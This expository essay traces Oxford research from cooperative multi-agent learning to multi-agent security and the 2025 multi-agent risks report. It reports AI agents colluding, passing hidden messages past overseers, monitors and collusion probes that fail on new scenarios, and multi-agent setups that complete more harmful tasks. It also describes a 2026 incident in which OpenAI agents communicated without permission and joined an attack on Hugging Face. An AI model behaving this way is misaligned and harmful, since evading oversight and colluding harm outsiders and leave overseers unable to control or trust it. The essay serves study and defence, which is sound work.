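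The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the best possible self-play score instead of compatibility with strangers, the more capable models wrote programs with a *larger* gap between self-play and cross-play. These models were better both at inventing private conventions and at avoiding them on request. The old problem remains, but a developer who knows about it can now do a good deal to avoid it by asking for compatibility with strangers.

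### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested what an agent does when it could gain at its partner's expense, which none of these games does. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* presents it as the successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which was for reinforcement learning agents. It therefore came directly out of a DeepMind benchmark, though Foerster had co-written the report on the 2023 contest.

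The contest's five kinds of story involved the merchants, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show who talked before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. All entrants had to use the same language model and submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, do sums or tell the model what to consider before it spoke. This kept rich teams from winning by using a bigger model.

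Entrants could practise on published scenarios, but the final test was cross-play with conflicting interests, using 14 new scenarios and unfamiliar partners. In "visitor" mode, a single copy of the agent joined a group with its own habits, and did well if it recognised and followed a cooperative custom. In "resident" mode, copies of the agent formed the majority, and were tested on whether they kept cooperating alongside a minority who behaved differently. The best entries then played each other.

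The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible score in each scenario and 1 is the best. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the logs, agents lost track of their goals or became selfish in ways their designers had not intended. A Stalker can't fail in this way, because its goal isn't text that it has to keep track of.

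How much the entrants improved on simple agents depends on the comparison. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 15 of the 25 entries beat the best of the ready-made agents. Smith and colleagues allowed for chance and found only five clearly better than their "rational agent" baseline. Several entrants reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the published stories. The contest used one small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

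Persuasion was the ability that best separated the top agents from the baseline. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had worried about skills that serve manipulation as well as cooperation, and persuasion is clearly one of them.

Chandler Smith, the report's first author, helped run the contest before he came to Oxford. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page lists him in 2024 as its research engineer and as a scholar at MATS, an AI safety training programme. He announced the winners that December. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chandler Smith* page calls him an "incoming" doctoral candidate, and the Foresight Institute's later *Chandler Smith* page lists him as a student of Torr and Schroeder de Witt. The 2025 report gives his affiliations as the foundation and Oxford. Lewis Hammond, already an Oxford doctoral student, also helped organise the contest, but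 Whiteson, Foerster, Torr and Schroeder de Witt did not. The contest was a Cooperative AI project with partners at DeepMind and several universities, and Smith then continued to work on its concerns in an Oxford lab. He was due to speak in a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in November 2026 on how well agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

Later experiments by others gave language models more room to compete. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game with secret objectives and private deals that nobody has to honour. Language-model agents kept their deals more reliably than people did. They also bargained less, accepting 67.6 per cent of deals without a counteroffer, against 56.3 per cent for people. New prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science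 of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in a simpler setting, social dilemmas played only once. In game theory, defecting is a selfish player's best move in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so it need not be a flaw in reasoning. Better reasoning may even make cooperation harder to achieve without contracts or other outside support.

### FLAIR's route to language models

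Foerster's group did not turn to language models as soon as ChatGPT appeared. *Jakob N. Foerster*, his page on the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 12 preprints from 2023, and none appears to be about language models. The closest is about a generative model of stock-market orders. He had worked on pretrained transformers, the type of network behind language models, in one paper in 2021.

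The change begins in February 2024 with *Rainbow Teaming*, an automated method for testing a language model's robustness by generating many varied prompts to find where it misbehaves. Mikayel Samvelyan, first author of the StarCraft benchmark paper, was also first author of this one, and Foerster was one of his eleven co-authors. Two related papers on the risks and opportunities of open-source generative AI followed in April and May, with Foerster, Torr and Schroeder de Witt among their many authors. Judging by their titles, none of these three papers was about cooperation between agents. They were among the 15 preprints that dblp lists for Foerster in the first five months of 2024, and the rest were mainly about reinforcement learning.

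In January 2025, Foerster still kept some distance from AI safety. Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, asked him how he made sure his lab's methods were safe. He answered that the lab's algorithms could solve only the tasks they were trained on and were not the powerful generative systems "that come with their own set of safety concerns". He added that someone could still misuse the lab's algorithms, and that open science was his only long-term hope for AI safety. The biography below the interview already described zero-shot coordination as a step towards "safe" human-AI coordination.

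The papers that followed address largely the same scientific question the group studied in 2020, now with language models as agents. Dizdarević and colleagues included language models among their Hanabi players in 2025. The studies by Hayler's and Chirra's teams appeared in 2026 under the name of BOLD, the joint lab that FLAIR became part of that year. Both teams define their task as a Dec-POMDP with a shared reward, as the QMIX researchers had in 2018, and Hayler's team reuses the cat-and-dog game from off-belief learning.

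In the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of 2026 fellows, Shashank Reddy Chirra describes his research as building agents that can negotiate and debate when their objectives are mixed. On the same page, Alistair Letcher, another of Foerster's students, says he thinks aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else.

### Safety claims before and after ChatGPT

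OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table shows when the Oxford researchers and their co-authors made their main public statements about harm, relative to that date. The dates of the two Cooperative AI items come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog.

| Date | Statement | Agents concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Foerster and colleagues warn of "disastrous outcomes" if learning agents don't develop reciprocity | Reinforcement learners |
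| 29 October 2022 | Schroeder de Witt calls two learning methods "unsafe for real-world deployment" | Reinforcement learners |
| *30 November 2022* | *Release of ChatGPT* | |
| 2023 | Foerster says that obscure messages between AI systems might be a safety issue | Hanabi agents and, in future, language models |
| February 2024 | Samvelyan, Foerster and colleagues publish Rainbow Teaming | Language models |
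| April 2024 | Foerster, Torr, Schroeder de Witt and others assess the risks of open-source models | Generative AI |
| 19 February 2025 | Hammond, Foerster, Schroeder de Witt and many others publish a report on multi-agent risks | Advanced AI agents in general |

ChatGPT was released too late to have caused these developments. The claim that one learning agent could exploit another was published a month earlier and rested on experiments with reinforcement learning. Earlier in 2022, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt had also co-written papers on deceptive attacks and on hidden messages, work that began what became multi-agent security. A Cooperative AI Foundation grant had been supporting FLAIR since 2021.

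The date is a rough dividing line, though, because researchers knew about large language models well before the public did. Rohin Shah had already suggested using them for Cooperative AI in his comments on the 2020 agenda. The researchers' statements also became broader. Schroeder de Witt's 2022 warning was about particular learning rules in small games, and few people outside the field could have encountered an agent that used them. From 2024 the researchers were writing about systems that the public already used, and by 2025 about populations of agents.

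## How did multi-agent security become a research field at Oxford?

In October 2022, Schroeder de Witt compared publishing an opponent-shaping method to disclosing a software vulnerability. Over the next few years he built a research programme on that comparison. He calls the programme multi-agent security, and his University of Oxford page describes it as a field he "recently defined".

### From team play to security

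The University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects*, a page for students looking for projects, shows roughly how his subjects have changed. The earliest of his own papers on it, *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has Foerster, Torr and Whiteson among its authors and belongs with the cooperative work of that period. It is about teammates who coordinate without sending messages, by relying on facts that each can tell the others also know. The page now lists it as background reading for a project on undetectable threats, one of which is that AI agents might communicate without any monitor noticing. The same paper can serve both subjects because coordination without messages is useful to a StarCraft team but also worrying to anyone who has to supervise the agents.

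A 2024 paper with Foerster, also listed on the page, has elements of both. It is about detecting when a reinforcement learning agent meets conditions unlike those it trained in, a monitoring problem that still requires reinforcement learning to study.

The name "multi-agent security" reached a wider audience in August 2023, when Mehta (2023) invited papers in *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* for the first workshop on the subject, held at NeurIPS that December. The workshop's NeurIPS page, *Multi-Agent Security*, gives the subtitle "Security as Key to AI Safety" and lists six organisers, with Schroeder de Witt first and without Whiteson, Foerster or Torr.

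The subtitle made a claim about safety, but the call for papers was much broader. On MASEC's *Submissions* page (2023), the organisers extended "security" beyond data to include people's freedom from threats and coercion, and the security of companies and nations. Their topics ranged from backdoors in models to network congestion and fairness, with multi-agent reinforcement learning listed under foundational research. Almost anyone who studied interacting agents could have found a topic that fit their work. This breadth probably helped bring separate fields together, but it left the new field's limits unclear.

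Some speakers came from research on games. Gleave's *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI* described how superhuman Go programs lose to a simple adversarial strategy, even though strong play in a zero-sum game should leave little to exploit. Khan, Willi and Lu, who had worked on opponent shaping, co-wrote a contributed talk with others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2023) previewed the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

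Schroeder de Witt was leading his own group, OWL, in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science by 2025, when the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences made him a fellow. OWL's stated aim is "technical assurance", meaning auditable evidence that an AI system will stay within set safety and security bounds even when someone tries to push it outside them. The group works on theory, tests and benchmarks, and selected capabilities and applications. It calls itself "method-agnostic" and lists MARL as one tool alongside cryptography, game theory and the study of models' internal workings.

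Some of OWL's work develops capabilities rather than defences. One student project covers autonomous agents for cyber attack as well as defence, and one of the group's papers is about training several language models to reason better together. OWL says it builds such things because researchers need them to characterise the risks and test the defences. That is a fair reason, though a group with no interest in safety might run some of the same experiments.

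### A leak in which nobody breaks a rule

Schroeder de Witt set out the field in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which he first released in May 2025 as its only author. He defined multi-agent security as securing networks of AI agents against threats that emerge or grow through the agents' interactions with each other, with people and with institutions. These interactions can be indirect, as when two agents use the same database. His main claim is that individually secure agents can form an insecure system.

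For example, an office might have three agents. The payroll and pensions agents may each give out the average salary of any group of five or more people, but never one person's salary. A planning agent, preparing a budget, asks the payroll agent about a team of six and learns that their average salary is £50,000. It then asks the pensions agent about the five members who have been there for over a year, and learns that their average is £48,000. The planning agent can now work out that the sixth member, Priya, who joined last month, earns £60,000.

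Six salaries averaging £50,000 come to £300,000, and five averaging £48,000 come to £240,000, so Priya earns £60,000. If the planning agent puts both averages in a report that the team can read, any of her colleagues can do the same subtraction. The payroll and pensions agents followed their rules, and the planning agent's task may have had nothing to do with Priya.

Each rule covers one agent's messages, but Priya's privacy depends on all the agents' messages combined. In a shorter example from the paper's 2026 revision, a permission system may allow an agent both to read a private file and to write to an outside destination, so checking each action separately misses a leak that combines them.

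One example is enough to prove that secure agents *can* form an insecure system. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice and how insecure the resulting systems are.

### Ten classes of threat

The revised paper sorts threats into ten classes. The descriptions in the table are simplified.

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy leaks | Private information gets out through one agent, or through several agents' messages taken together |
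| Collusion | Agents secretly work together against the people they are supposed to serve |
| Exploitation | An agent with more computing power, data or trust takes advantage of others, for instance by opponent shaping |
| Swarm attacks | Many weak agents overwhelm a target that could resist any one of them |
| Heterogeneous attacks | Someone combines models with different abilities and safeguards to do what no single one would do |
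| Attacks on overseers | Agents deceive or get round the systems that monitor them |
| Cascades | A fault or a malicious message spreads from agent to agent |
| Conflict | Agents with partly opposed interests harm each other or exhaust a shared resource |
| Physical attacks | False sensor readings from one robot mislead a whole fleet |
| Social manipulation | Many agents that seem independent persuade people of the same falsehood |

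The "conflict" class includes the social dilemmas that Dafoe and colleagues had assigned to Cooperative AI. Calling it a security threat when two selfish agents both defect in a prisoner's dilemma stretches the word, since neither is attacking anyone in the ordinary sense. The revision allows for this by making the presence of an attacker one of eight ways in which threats vary. Others include whether anyone can trace the harm to its source and whether anyone can undo it. The harm in Priya's case is hard to undo, since the company can delete the report but can't make her colleagues forget the figure.

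### What protection costs

The company could stop the leak by keeping a shared record of every average released and having each agent check it before answering. A manager with a good reason to know both averages would then get only one, which the paper calls a trade-off between security and utility. The record would also show who had asked about whose pay, so it would need protection too. This is a "security-security" trade-off, in which meeting one security requirement makes another harder to meet.

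A few of the defences in the paper have measured results. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) put three filters around a travel-planning agent. One converts incoming requests into a fixed format, another removes personal details the task does not need, and the third checks each proposed action. Leaks of private data fell from 70 per cent to under 2 per cent, and the agent could still do its job.

Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, in which a malicious message could spread from one agent to the rest and cause an explosion. They gave each agent a false memory of refusing such a message and warning the others. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7 to 90.0 per cent, while the agents accepted harmless but unusual requests about as often as before (87.6 per cent, against 87.1).

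Rewriting every message between agents, as a precaution against hidden content, reduced the agents' performance much more. In ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together, the agents produced 15 fully working games in 50 attempts. They produced four with rewriting and three with a more careful form of it.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), defends against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads it. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads outside text but can't use tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against rules about where that data may go. In a standard test, this stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. The same kind of tracking might have caught the salary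 leak if a single program had controlled all three agents, but protecting whole networks of agents this way is still an open problem.

Researchers have also tried to detect collusion from models' internal activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues (2026) scored each agent's activations for signs of deception and combined the scores across the group. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) repeated the test, and the method again separated colluding from honest groups perfectly on the main set of scenarios. On unfamiliar scenarios, it caught only 17 to 23 per cent of the colluding groups at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That figure is uncertain because each set had at most 36 honest cases, too few to measure such a low false-alarm rate.

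### From one author to 24

The 2025 version was unfinished, and a note in it invited readers to contribute. By the revision of April 2026, the paper had 24 authors. Some had been involved since the 2023 workshop, where Chandler Smith and Ayush Chopra had presented and which Klaudia Krawiecka had helped to organise. Smith was also one of four people whom Schroeder de Witt thanked for comments in 2025.

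The revision draws in other fields, with new material on legal liability, robots and household devices, how people come to trust bad advice, and a technique from operating-system security that reconstructs an attack from a computer's logs. The 2025 list had eleven classes of threat, including stealth and the spontaneous emergence of harmful behaviour. The revision treats those two as difficulties common to the whole subject, and adds physical attacks as a class. It also turns a speculative section on security in an age of decentralised superintelligence into an epilogue, and puts a section on governance in its place.

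The governance section treats defence as a social dilemma. A company that monitors its agents carefully pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others whose agents deal with them, so companies will tend to monitor too little. The section also cites Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that telling agents in simulated markets not to collude on prices had no measurable effect, whereas rules that a separate program enforced with penalties reduced collusion.

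Several of the paper's case studies, including the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", come from the February 2025 multi-agent risk report, which has its own security chapter. The two documents are therefore not independent signs that a field was forming. The list of 24 authors is also not evidence that 24 people changed what they worked on, since a broad survey can include research they were already doing under other labels.

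### The claim put to the test

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often the main claim holds. Its four authors, including Schroeder de Witt, were at OWL, Carnegie Mellon University and the training programme MATS. They took existing sets of harmful requests for agents that browse the web, write code or use a desktop computer, and gave each request to a single agent and then to groups of agents running on the same model. They varied only how the agents divided the work, which agents could talk to each other and what each could remember. They tried 13 of these arrangements, and also gave the agents harmless tasks to see whether safer arrangements were less useful.

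The table gives some results for GPT-4o, the main model in the study, as rounded percentages of tasks completed.

| Arrangement | Harmful, browser | Harmful, code | Harmful, desktop | Harmless, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 | 9 | 5 | 93 |
| Coordinator directing four specialists | 31 | 18 | 9 | 98 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16 | 43 | 16 | 95 |
| Four specialists, all in contact, no coordinator | 7 | 21 | 14 | 81 |

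Most groups were less secure than the single agent. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the division of work: each specialist sees only its own piece, and the coordinator hands out the pieces without judging the whole, so no agent takes responsibility for refusing. When all the agents could see the full request, more of them refused it. But no arrangement was safest for every kind of task. Of the three group designs, the one with a coordinator was the riskiest in the browser and the least risky for code. A coordinator with a single helper completed only 5 per cent of the harmful browser tasks, half the single agent's rate.

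The headline figure, that groups could be up to 3.8 times as vulnerable with no loss of usefulness, comes from a coordinator with two specialists, which completed 38 per cent of the harmful browser tasks. Hagag and colleagues add that groups of specialists did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks, completing 98 per cent against 93. With only 42 tasks, that is a difference of two (41 against 39), so it is safer to conclude only that usefulness didn't fall. The desktop results can't be used to judge usefulness, because the agents failed nearly all the harmless tasks there.

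The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement of the agents. In every arrangement, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL, an open model with weaker safety training, went from 9 per cent alone to 40 per cent with two specialists. Better individual agents removed most of the problem in two of the three settings, which is awkward for a field founded on the idea that securing each agent is not enough. In the third setting, the desktop, even strong models became somewhat more vulnerable under simple delegation.

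Hagag and colleagues studied only a malicious user who asks for something harmful. They did not test monitoring agents, infected agents or leaks like Priya's. Her case involves no harmful request to refuse, so it is hard to see how better refusals would help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent language-model systems, also states that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the roles and what needs protecting. It recommends that researchers report which features of the system they varied.

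### How much of it is new?

The main claim, in its general form, is decades old. Daryl McCullough showed in 1988 that systems that each meet a formal definition of secrecy can fail to meet it once connected. The subtraction that exposed Priya's salary is a familiar problem for statistical agencies, which must publish totals without revealing individuals. Hagag and colleagues say it is unsurprising in principle that groups of agents are harder to secure, and present their contribution as measuring how much harder.

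Distributed systems researchers have also long studied how to handle dishonest participants. Lamport and colleagues showed in 1982 how computers can reach agreement when some of them send false messages. Without digital signatures, this works only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty, so a group of four can tolerate one. Other researchers have worked on reputation systems, on access rules that treat no machine as trusted by default, and on ways to compute a joint result without revealing the inputs.

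The multi-agent security researchers have three replies. The most modest is in the 2025 paper, where Schroeder de Witt accepts that the threats he describes partly overlap with known ones. He claims only that, as far as he knows, nobody had put the combination into "a coherent framing", and his survey justifies that claim.

In a more technical reply, Hagag and colleagues point out that older guarantees often depend on messages with fixed meanings and on agents that follow a protocol, whereas language-model agents can write anything. They are right that this assumption fails. The 1982 result has a related problem, because it holds only if a limited number of participants are faulty. If all four run on the same model, one misleading document might make them all faulty.

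The third reply is in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), which proposes additions to a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. The paper distinguishes the new field from older work on securing multi-agent systems by its scope, which includes people and institutions, and by its "anticipatory ambition", meaning that researchers look for attacks that are possible in principle before anyone has carried them out. The second distinction is weak, because cryptographers have always worked that way. The paper also presents itself as a sign that the field is already influencing standards, but proposing changes to a guide doesn't show that they were adopted.

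### What carried over from MARL

One of the new field's tools came directly from Foerster and Whiteson. Their 2018 method COMA compares a team's result with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* considers using the same idea to identify which agent caused a security failure. It also considers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that takes the amount each participant adds on joining and averages it across every order in which the participants could join.

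Priya's case shows why neither method is enough. If either the payroll agent or the pensions agent had withheld its average, the leak would not have happened, so COMA's comparison assigns each of them full responsibility. The leak also needs the planning agent to combine the figures. Whichever of the three joins last completes the leak, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the blame. Both methods correctly show that the agents' actions mattered, but neither can show that the fault lay in the company's rules. The revised paper also objects that these methods were made for teams with a common goal and a known reward, and that a malicious agent can disguise its contribution.

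Multi-agent security researchers kept the idea of opponent shaping but now describe it as a threat. They present the paper "Model-Free Opponent Shaping" as a case study in exploitation, though its experiments are the same.

Partial observation remained a criterion for judging benchmarks. The revision criticizes security benchmarks for rarely giving agents different information, which means a high score may reflect one capable model instead of good coordination. It calls for tasks that no agent can solve using only its own information. Ellis and colleagues had made nearly the same criticism of the StarCraft benchmark in 2022.

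Multi-agent security research largely dropped the shared reward and centralised training, because the agents may have different owners, as with the merchants in Fruitville. Hagag and colleagues used already trained models from several companies instead of training agents themselves. They changed the connections between the models and counted what got through.

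## How does the 2025 report turn coordination problems into AI risks?

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and 43 co-authors. Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, who had both worked on QMIX, each led a section. The report included their earlier subject, how a team of agents learns to act together, in its list of risks.

CAIF researchers organised the report after talks in 2023 with members of the UK government's AI Safety Task Force, now the AI Security Institute. That year, CAIF and the safety research organisation Apart Research held a hackathon that produced some of the case studies.

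### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and his co-authors sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. *Conflict* happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as two sellers' agents keeping prices high.

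The 2025 report defines "conflict" much more broadly than ordinary speech does. The term covers war, but also a prisoner's dilemma in which both players defect. One example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. "Collusion" normally means rivals working together in secret, but the report also uses it for agents that share a goal people would not want them to pursue.

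The seven risk factors are conditions that can lead to these failures. The table gives an example of each from the report.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to mislead others about market conditions |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times, and correct answers to questions about them fell from 96 to under 60 per cent |
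| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favour bad traits | Over simulated generations, GPT-4 agents became less cooperative while Claude agents did not |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other set off runaway effects | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make dangerous ones | Automated military deterrence |
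| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | The section has no case study |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new threats and weaknesses | Two models together wrote vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts, against under 3 per cent for either alone |

The 2025 report includes a risk only if the presence of other agents makes a real difference, so it leaves out the problem of aligning one agent with one person.

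### Who wrote which part

An appendix lists each author's role. Hammond organised and edited the report and led the collusion section. Foerster led the miscoordination section, with guidance from Michael Dennis, a co-author of the 2021 critique of other-play. Schroeder de Witt led the security section. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk led the conflict section with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Akbir Khan, who had worked on opponent shaping, led the discussion of what the risks mean for AI safety.

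Only four of the 44 authors list Oxford as an affiliation: Hammond, Foerster, Schroeder de Witt and Sumeet Motwani. Whiteson and Torr are not authors. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so readers can't assume that the most alarming sentences are Foerster's personal views. But the appendix shows that he and Schroeder de Witt took charge of the subjects they already knew best.

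### Old problems under new labels

Foerster's section describes three main forms of miscoordination, and all of them were familiar from the earlier research.

*Incompatible strategies* are the Hanabi problem of clashing conventions. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side, but dangerous if they don't. Designers of chess or Go programs don't face this problem, because in a two-player game of pure conflict an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent.

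*Credit assignment* is the problem, familiar from StarCraft, of working out which agent's action earned a shared reward. *Limited interactions* covers agents that have rarely or never interacted, and includes zero-shot coordination.

The section also cites the QMIX paper, but only in lists of research on agents with identical goals. Hammond and his co-authors write that researchers usually do such work for the practical and computational advantages of decentralised control. That is a fair description of what the QMIX researchers wrote in 2018, and it doesn't recast QMIX as safety work.

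Credit assignment fits the new label least well. Difficulty with it makes learning slow or unsuccessful, and a team that hasn't learned its job will usually fail in the simulator, where its developers can see the failure. The 2025 report's section gives no example of resulting harm. Incompatible conventions are more worrying because developers can miss them when the training score is excellent.

Other Oxford work appears under different headings. Foerster's 2016 research on agents that invent their own signals is listed under information asymmetries, as work on how agents can share what they know, and under collusion, as evidence that agents might communicate in ways people can't interpret. Opponent shaping is among the possible remedies for conflict, though according to the report nobody had yet achieved any real transfer of such methods to language-model agents. The headings reflect how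 a method might be used, so opponent shaping can be a remedy here and a threat in multi-agent security.

### The ambulance experiment

Motwani contributed a new driving experiment to show that agents with a shared goal can still fail. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4 turned the two sets of rules into pairs of questions and answers, which people then checked.

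In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, converted the scene into text for both driving models. Each then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run counted as a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

The fine-tuned pair blocked it in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. Hammond and his co-authors conclude that agents meeting for the first time can't always declare their conventions to each other. They acknowledge that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous steering.

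The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is unsurprising because the experimenters trained the models to follow opposing conventions. In Hanabi, by contrast, nobody chose the clashing codes. The ambulance experiment shows the harm such a clash could cause, but not how likely one is.

It also lacks a comparison with two models that had both learned the American rule, which would have shown whether the clash caused the failures or fine-tuning had simply made GPT-3.5 a worse driver. The clash is the more likely cause, since the models often disagreed about which side to take. A manufacturer could avoid this particular failure by having its cars follow local traffic law. Coordination is harder when no law or custom settles the matter and the agents have no time to discuss it.

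### Failures that should ease, and failures that may not

The 2025 report opens its section on miscoordination by conceding that it is reasonable to expect these problems to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though they may still pose risks in the near term. A footnote adds that conflict and collusion, by contrast, may get worse as capabilities improve.

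The game with ten levers illustrates the reasoning. If the players could talk, one could say "lever four" and the other would pull it, because both want to match and the speaker has no reason to lie. StarCraft and Hanabi are hard partly because the units can't send messages and the card players can't speak freely, whereas language-model agents can usually do both.

Communication helps less in a conflict, because a more skilful agent is still bargaining for its own side and may gain by deceiving the other. With collusion, better communication is part of the danger. In one study that Hammond and his co-authors describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. A few models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but the results are consistent with what the footnote suggests.

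The concession makes it harder to defend the purely cooperative research as protection against catastrophe, because the gravest scenarios usually involve systems far more capable than today's, where miscoordination should be mildest. It also appears in the section that Foerster led, so it can't be dismissed as an outsider's misunderstanding.

The remaining risks are real but arise in fewer situations. Two vehicles may have only a fraction of a second to react. Privacy rules may stop agents from sharing what they know. In an unfamiliar situation, agents may not detect that they need to agree on something, or may use the same word for different things because their tools differ. Research on zero-shot coordination is worth doing because it could prevent accidents in such cases.

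The concession is also only an expectation, and the language models' mixed results in Overcooked and the cat-and-dog game support it only in part.

### How far do the authors speak of catastrophe?

The 2025 report cites well-known books on existential risk by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and others, and introduces that literature with the words "more speculatively". It also praises earlier work that imagined how people might bring about a catastrophe by handing decisions to AI systems. Its stated aim is to give more concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

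Most of the 13 case studies fit that description. One concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Drivers paid more, but the harm was not catastrophic. The most alarming cases are military. In one simulation, language models controlled eight nations, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start.

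The report's language goes further in places. Its discussion of AI safety mentions an eventual "loss of control", and it treats the risks as urgent throughout. Yet the authors knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents. Of the factors in the report, this is the closest to the idea of a swarm with a will of its own. The conclusion also says that most of the risks the report describes have not yet emerged. The report offers very little evidence that AI could cause human extinction beyond references to other people's arguments.

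### Why loyal agents might still do harm

The 2025 report's most ambitious claim is that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". Hammond and his co-authors call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. The claim goes further than the Cooperative AI agenda, which had already pointed out that two such agents can both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

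A version of what economists call the traveller's dilemma shows that this is possible. Suppose two firms each have an agent that chooses how many days to test the firm's product, from 0 to 100. Both firms gain one point for each day of the *shorter* test, because a fault in either product would hurt them both. If one firm tests for less time, it reaches the market first and takes 2 points from the other.

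If both agents test for 100 days, each gets 100 points. But if one agent cuts its test to 99 days, it gets 99 + 2 = 101, and the other gets 97. The other agent then does best by testing for 98 days, which earns it 100 points. Each agent can always gain by testing for one day less than the other, until neither tests at all and both get nothing.

Each firm has lost 100, even though both agents have served their firms faithfully at every step and the two objectives never differ by more than 4 points. If the longest possible test is 1,000 days, the loss is 1,000 and the objectives still differ by at most 4 points.

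One weakness of the argument is that it shows only where the undercutting would lead if neither a contract nor the prospect of meeting again stopped it. It doesn't show how often to expect disaster.

Some of the disagreement is also about what "alignment" means. The authors note that other writers use the word in a more demanding sense, in which an aligned system must do what is good or beneficial. On that definition, an agent that helped to cause a disaster for everyone would probably not count as aligned. But the difficulty would remain, because developers would have to build agents that sometimes put the common good ahead of their own customers, and customers may prefer to buy something else.

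A single agent acting for both firms would choose 100 days for each. Hammond and his co-authors regard this as a partial solution, since someone must then decide how that agent should weigh the interests of the people it serves. They also accept that aligned agents can do little if those people have badly conflicting interests, and suggest that it may sometimes be better not to deploy agents at all. But they reply that completely opposed interests seem rare, whereas well-meaning people are often drawn into conflicts that leave everyone worse off.

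### The agents that found each other

In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began communicating without permission. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

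The three investigators, two from METR (an independent evaluator of AI systems) and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so many transcripts that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

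Under the 2025 definitions this was collusion, since the agents cooperated when people didn't want them to, and an outsider was harmed as a result. It was nearly the opposite of miscoordination, because agents that had never met divided up the work and developed shared norms for managing it. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This is what one would expect if capable agents find it easier to cooperate, including when they shouldn't, though a single incident can't establish a trend.

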